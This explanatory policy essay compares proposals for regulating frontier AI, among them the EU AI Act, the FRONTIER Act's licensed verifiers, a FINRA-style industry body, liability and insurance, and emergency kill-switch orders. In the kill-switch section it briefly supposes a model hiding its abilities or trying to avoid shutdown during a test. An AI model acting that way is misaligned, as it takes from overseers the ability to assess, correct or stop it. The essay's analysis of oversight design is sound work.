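Guha and colleagues examine disclosure, registration, auditing and licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* and identify a more general problem they call "regulatory mismatch", in which a rule does not address the harm that prompted it. A published safety framework may help a journalist or an investor, but it will not stop a thief who has copied the model's weights. Registration has a similar weakness, because a broad definition of AI will bring in thousands of entries about harmless software, while a narrow one may miss the dangerous systems.

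Disclosure can still provide useful evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the hope that it will inform later policy. Its effect may also reach beyond the three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

### The EU's power to intervene after release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

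The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

A developer can still release a model without waiting for the Commission's answer, so the EU system is not approval regulation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the EU generally relies on manufacturers to declare that their own products comply, whereas an American draft bill would require an independent assessment. Under the EU system, as under a power to block, a developer could release a dangerous model before officials examine it.

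The Act covers a wider range of harms than the state laws. Its definition of systemic risk includes threats to public health and fundamental rights, and separate rules deal with high-risk uses such as hiring. But the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is therefore unclear how far the Act covers break-ins like those at Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests.

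Developers had a say in the code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Consulting developers does not prove capture, and the Commission would have struggled to write workable tests without them. Trade politics may be a larger concern, because the Commission both enforces the Act and negotiates trade with the United States. It could treat an American developer leniently to get a trade deal, or threaten the developer to gain leverage in the talks. A developer can appeal to the EU's courts, but the model may be off the market before they rule.

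Although governments agree on the broad outline of these laws, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and voluntary approaches, points out that they still disagree about key definitions and scope. Such details have often held up legislation.

### Private regulators with a public licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to get expert supervision without a large government agency. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private firms to achieve it. Each AI developer must hire one of these firms and follow its rules. The firms compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any firm whose clients miss the target.

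Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a civil service can, and could change their methods without waiting for a new law. But a developer choosing its own regulator may prefer a lenient one, so the government still has to notice when a regulator's standards slip. It can do this by counting harms if they are common enough. For a rare harm such as an engineered epidemic, a careless regulator could have as clean a record as a careful one for years.

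The closest bill to this idea is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It adds duties as developers get larger:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
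| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. It must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The FDA makes a similar judgment about drugs, but here a private firm makes it. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally, and the bill counts any loss of control as a reportable incident.

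A verifier must report at least every six months. Anthropic released three versions of Fable and Mythos in five months, so all three could have come out between two reports. The bill deals with this partly by requiring a new report within seven days if the verifier decides that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

After each report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer can release a model without a favourable opinion. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, although it requires the Commerce Department to make rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

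The bill has several defences against capture. A verifier must prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. It can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. A developer may not make payment for the yearly audits depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its verifier, and if only five companies need one, a verifier that loses one client could lose a fifth of the market.

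The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Firms may be unwilling to do the work without some protection, but under this rule a verifier that is merely careless could lose its licence without having to pay damages.

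Politicians would have less direct control over models than if the models themselves needed licences, but they would still control the verifiers. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could withdraw their licences, so an administration that wanted softer assessments could favour lenient firms. The bill also lets the government raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If a cheaper training method made a small model dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model.

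The most disputed part of the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules.

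An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would restrict a narrower range of state laws, but with no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

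Replacing state laws makes capture more damaging, because companies that weakened the federal system would no longer face stricter state rules. This concern would be smaller if the federal law set a minimum and let states go further.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees on 23 July (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service). The provisions described here come from the July bill, which Congress has not passed.

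### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a single industry body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. Under the proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

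If a model had to pass a private body's tests, the system would be approval regulation with that body holding the veto. The body could hire experts faster than a government agency, but most of the objections to licensing would still apply. Its tests would leave out discrimination, bad medical advice and job losses. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public would not trust an organisation that tested only for the risks that companies and security agencies fear.

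Capture is the most obvious risk. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so no single broker pays for much of it or controls it, but an AI body might depend on five developers. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to banks and other issuers paying credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that no industry money fund the writing of safety standards, though developers could help pay for shared testing equipment. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest over time.

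Small developers would have reason to worry if their largest competitors helped write the tests. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal. The executives' praise does not show that they want to exclude rivals, and the head of another large AI developer, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump that a national regulator was a flawed idea.

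Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because nearly a century of securities law supports it. FINRA enforces rules that Congress made, and the SEC reviews its work. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this support. An AI body without similar laws and a government agency to review its work would be weaker.

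Government supervision would expose a private AI regulator to political pressure, even though the president could not simply dismiss its directors. That protection might seem attractive after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to the SEC's control over it. An AI body would probably need a similar agency that could overrule its important decisions, and the president could dismiss the people who ran that agency.

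In July, the White House was reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style body, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved. The voluntary commitment that six companies signed in September did not create one.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability requires less foresight than any system of advance approval. Officials do not have to predict how people will use a model, because a court examines what happened and decides whether the developer should pay. Liability can cover almost any harm that a victim can prove, including harm from dangerous medical advice that a narrow licence would not cover. It would not cover job losses, and victims would struggle to trace harm to an open-weight model that a stranger had modified.

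The threat of a lawsuit can also make developers careful beforehand, but it works badly for harms larger than a company can pay for. Suppose that releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

$2 trillion × 0.001 = $2 billion.

A developer worth $500 billion could lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only

$500 billion × 0.001 = $500 million.

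A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for society but not for the company. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, the company's expected loss would fall to $250 million.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a developer causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the example, suppose the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first. Extra damages of $20 billion for that accident would make the expected payment $2 billion, equal to the expected catastrophic harm.

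This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them. But the court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts would disagree about that, just as they would before a release. The method also depends on an earlier accident serving as a warning. If the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself, nobody would have paid damages in time to prevent it.

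Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of the risk before an accident happens. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. American nuclear power is a precedent. Each reactor operator must buy $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident all operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about safety at the others. But the law limits what the industry must pay, so the public bears much of the cost of a larger disaster.

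Insurers would need better data to price cover for rare AI catastrophes. They may be reluctant to cover even ordinary mistakes. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several had sought permission to exclude AI from some business policies. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would cover a model, the effect would be the same as rejecting a licence, but no public official would explain the decision.

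An industry cannot easily capture many separate judges and juries, but it can ask legislators for immunity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, for example, proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they join a private certification scheme. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, could also choose their targets for political reasons, although they would have to persuade a court.

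Under liability rules, small developers do not need to pay for approval before competing, but one large judgment could bankrupt them. A start-up with few assets may also take bigger risks than Google would, because it has less to lose.

OpenAI's policy blueprint combines liability with testing. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate a model before release, but it could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes liability for severe harms as the backstop, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. It also notes that with roughly five frontier developers, a government team might do the assessments faster and more independently than the private firms that OpenAI prefers. In either case, liability would be a weak backstop for harm that money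 could not undo.

### Emergency orders to stop a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require companies to build ways to shut down or slow their most powerful models, and the Homeland Security secretary could order companies to use these controls in an emergency.

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue and generally apply to models that used $100 million of computing power. A shutdown order could follow a loss of control, an attempt by a model to hide its abilities, or conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. Small developers would be exempt, so the bill would do little to favour large ones.

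Under a proposed bipartisan bill, an AI company without a working kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and a company that ignored an order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on which models and incidents the bill covers.

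Some of these triggers could appear before anyone is hurt. If a model tried to avoid shutdown during a test, officials could act without waiting for it to succeed. But officials can use the power only if they hear about the problem, and a shutdown cannot recall a pathogen that someone has already made, or delete an open-weight model from other people's computers.

The FRONTIER Act contains a more detailed emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

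1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, which the secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. The government must show its evidence and justify the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons. Each renewal requires a new finding that the danger remains.
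4. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one.

These safeguards are much better than those Anthropic had in June, when the government did not publish its export-control order. Officials would have to send each emergency order to Congress within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure. An official could still try to avoid the clause by citing another reason, such as competition with China.

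But an emergency order would leave officials with much of the discretion that critics fear in a licence. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm above a certain size. On one reading, a present risk is enough, even if the harm is not close. A secretary might then argue that a model as capable as Mythos posed such a risk every day it was on sale.

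The bill also keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order in the ordinary way, although a developer could still argue that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional. A company that thought an order was punishment for criticising the president might have to wait 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The June export controls lasted less than three weeks, according to Roll Call, so the new procedure could block sales of a model for longer than those controls did. Faster court review would reduce this danger, even if the order stayed in force while the judge considered it.

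A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is less developed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the text. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and would give officials emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states adopt stronger protections.

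Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

### One agency for digital markets

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency that would cover much more than frontier models. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by using laws written for other industries and purposes. The export controls on Anthropic's models are one example. They think a law aimed only at a few frontier developers would be another partial fix.

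The argument rests on how AI companies depend on older digital businesses. They train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, usually with rented computing power. People reach the models through search engines, browsers and app stores. A company that controls one of these markets can favour its own AI product, regardless of safety test results. The proposed agency would therefore promote competition and protect personal data, as well as enforce rules on safety testing and transparency.

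Competition rules would address some of the concentration that exists without licensing. If a large company controlled the app store and kept a start-up from reaching customers, cheaper safety tests would not help the start-up much, but a competition rule might. The agency could also look for patterns that other regulators miss, such as identical hiring decisions.

The same breadth raises Thierer and Chilson's objection that an agency responsible for everything would need expertise in everything. Such an agency would probably be harder for AI developers alone to capture, because publishers, retailers and phone makers would want different things from it. But politicians would gain more ways to pressure a company. An official who could affect a company's app store, use of data and AI products could threaten one part of its business to get a concession in another.

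Creating such an agency would also take years. Guha and colleagues caution that regulatory goals can conflict. An auditor checking for racial bias, for example, may need data about race that privacy rules discourage companies from collecting. An agency with both duties could weigh them together, but Congress would still have to say which mattered more in a given case.

### Comparing the options

The ratings below are rough judgements, and the details of each law could change them.

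| Approach | Harms covered | Risk of capture | Risk of political misuse | Does it favour large firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Mainly catastrophic risks | Moderate | Low | Little, if small firms are exempt |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks and high-risk uses | Moderate | Moderate | Somewhat |
| Licensed auditors | Catastrophic risks | High if developers choose and pay them | Moderate | Little under the FRONTIER Act |
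| Industry body | Cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | High | Moderate | Yes, if large firms write the tests |
| Liability and insurance | Most harms that victims can prove, after they happen | Low in court, higher in Congress | Low | Mixed |
| Emergency orders | Severe dangers that officials notice in time | Moderate | High | Little |
| Broad digital agency | The widest range | Moderate | High | Less, if it promotes competition |
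| Broad licence | Many, though tests cannot settle most | High | High | Yes |
| Narrow licence | Catastrophic risks | Moderate to high | High without strict limits | Mainly over firms trying to catch up |

Combining these approaches can make each more useful. Incident reports would help officials decide when to use an emergency order, and audits would give courts evidence of carelessness. Insurers who hired the auditors would want to hear about risks, because they would have to pay for accidents. A narrow licence could then cover only the harms too large or too permanent for liability to handle. But some combinations would make the individual measures weaker. If passing an audit protected a developer from lawsuits, its insurer would have less reason to insist on a good audit, and if a weak federal law replaced state laws, state laws could no longer fill its gaps. Congress could begin with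 reporting, audits and a limited emergency power, and add a licence once officials had reliable tests. The risk of waiting is that an irreversible disaster could happen first.
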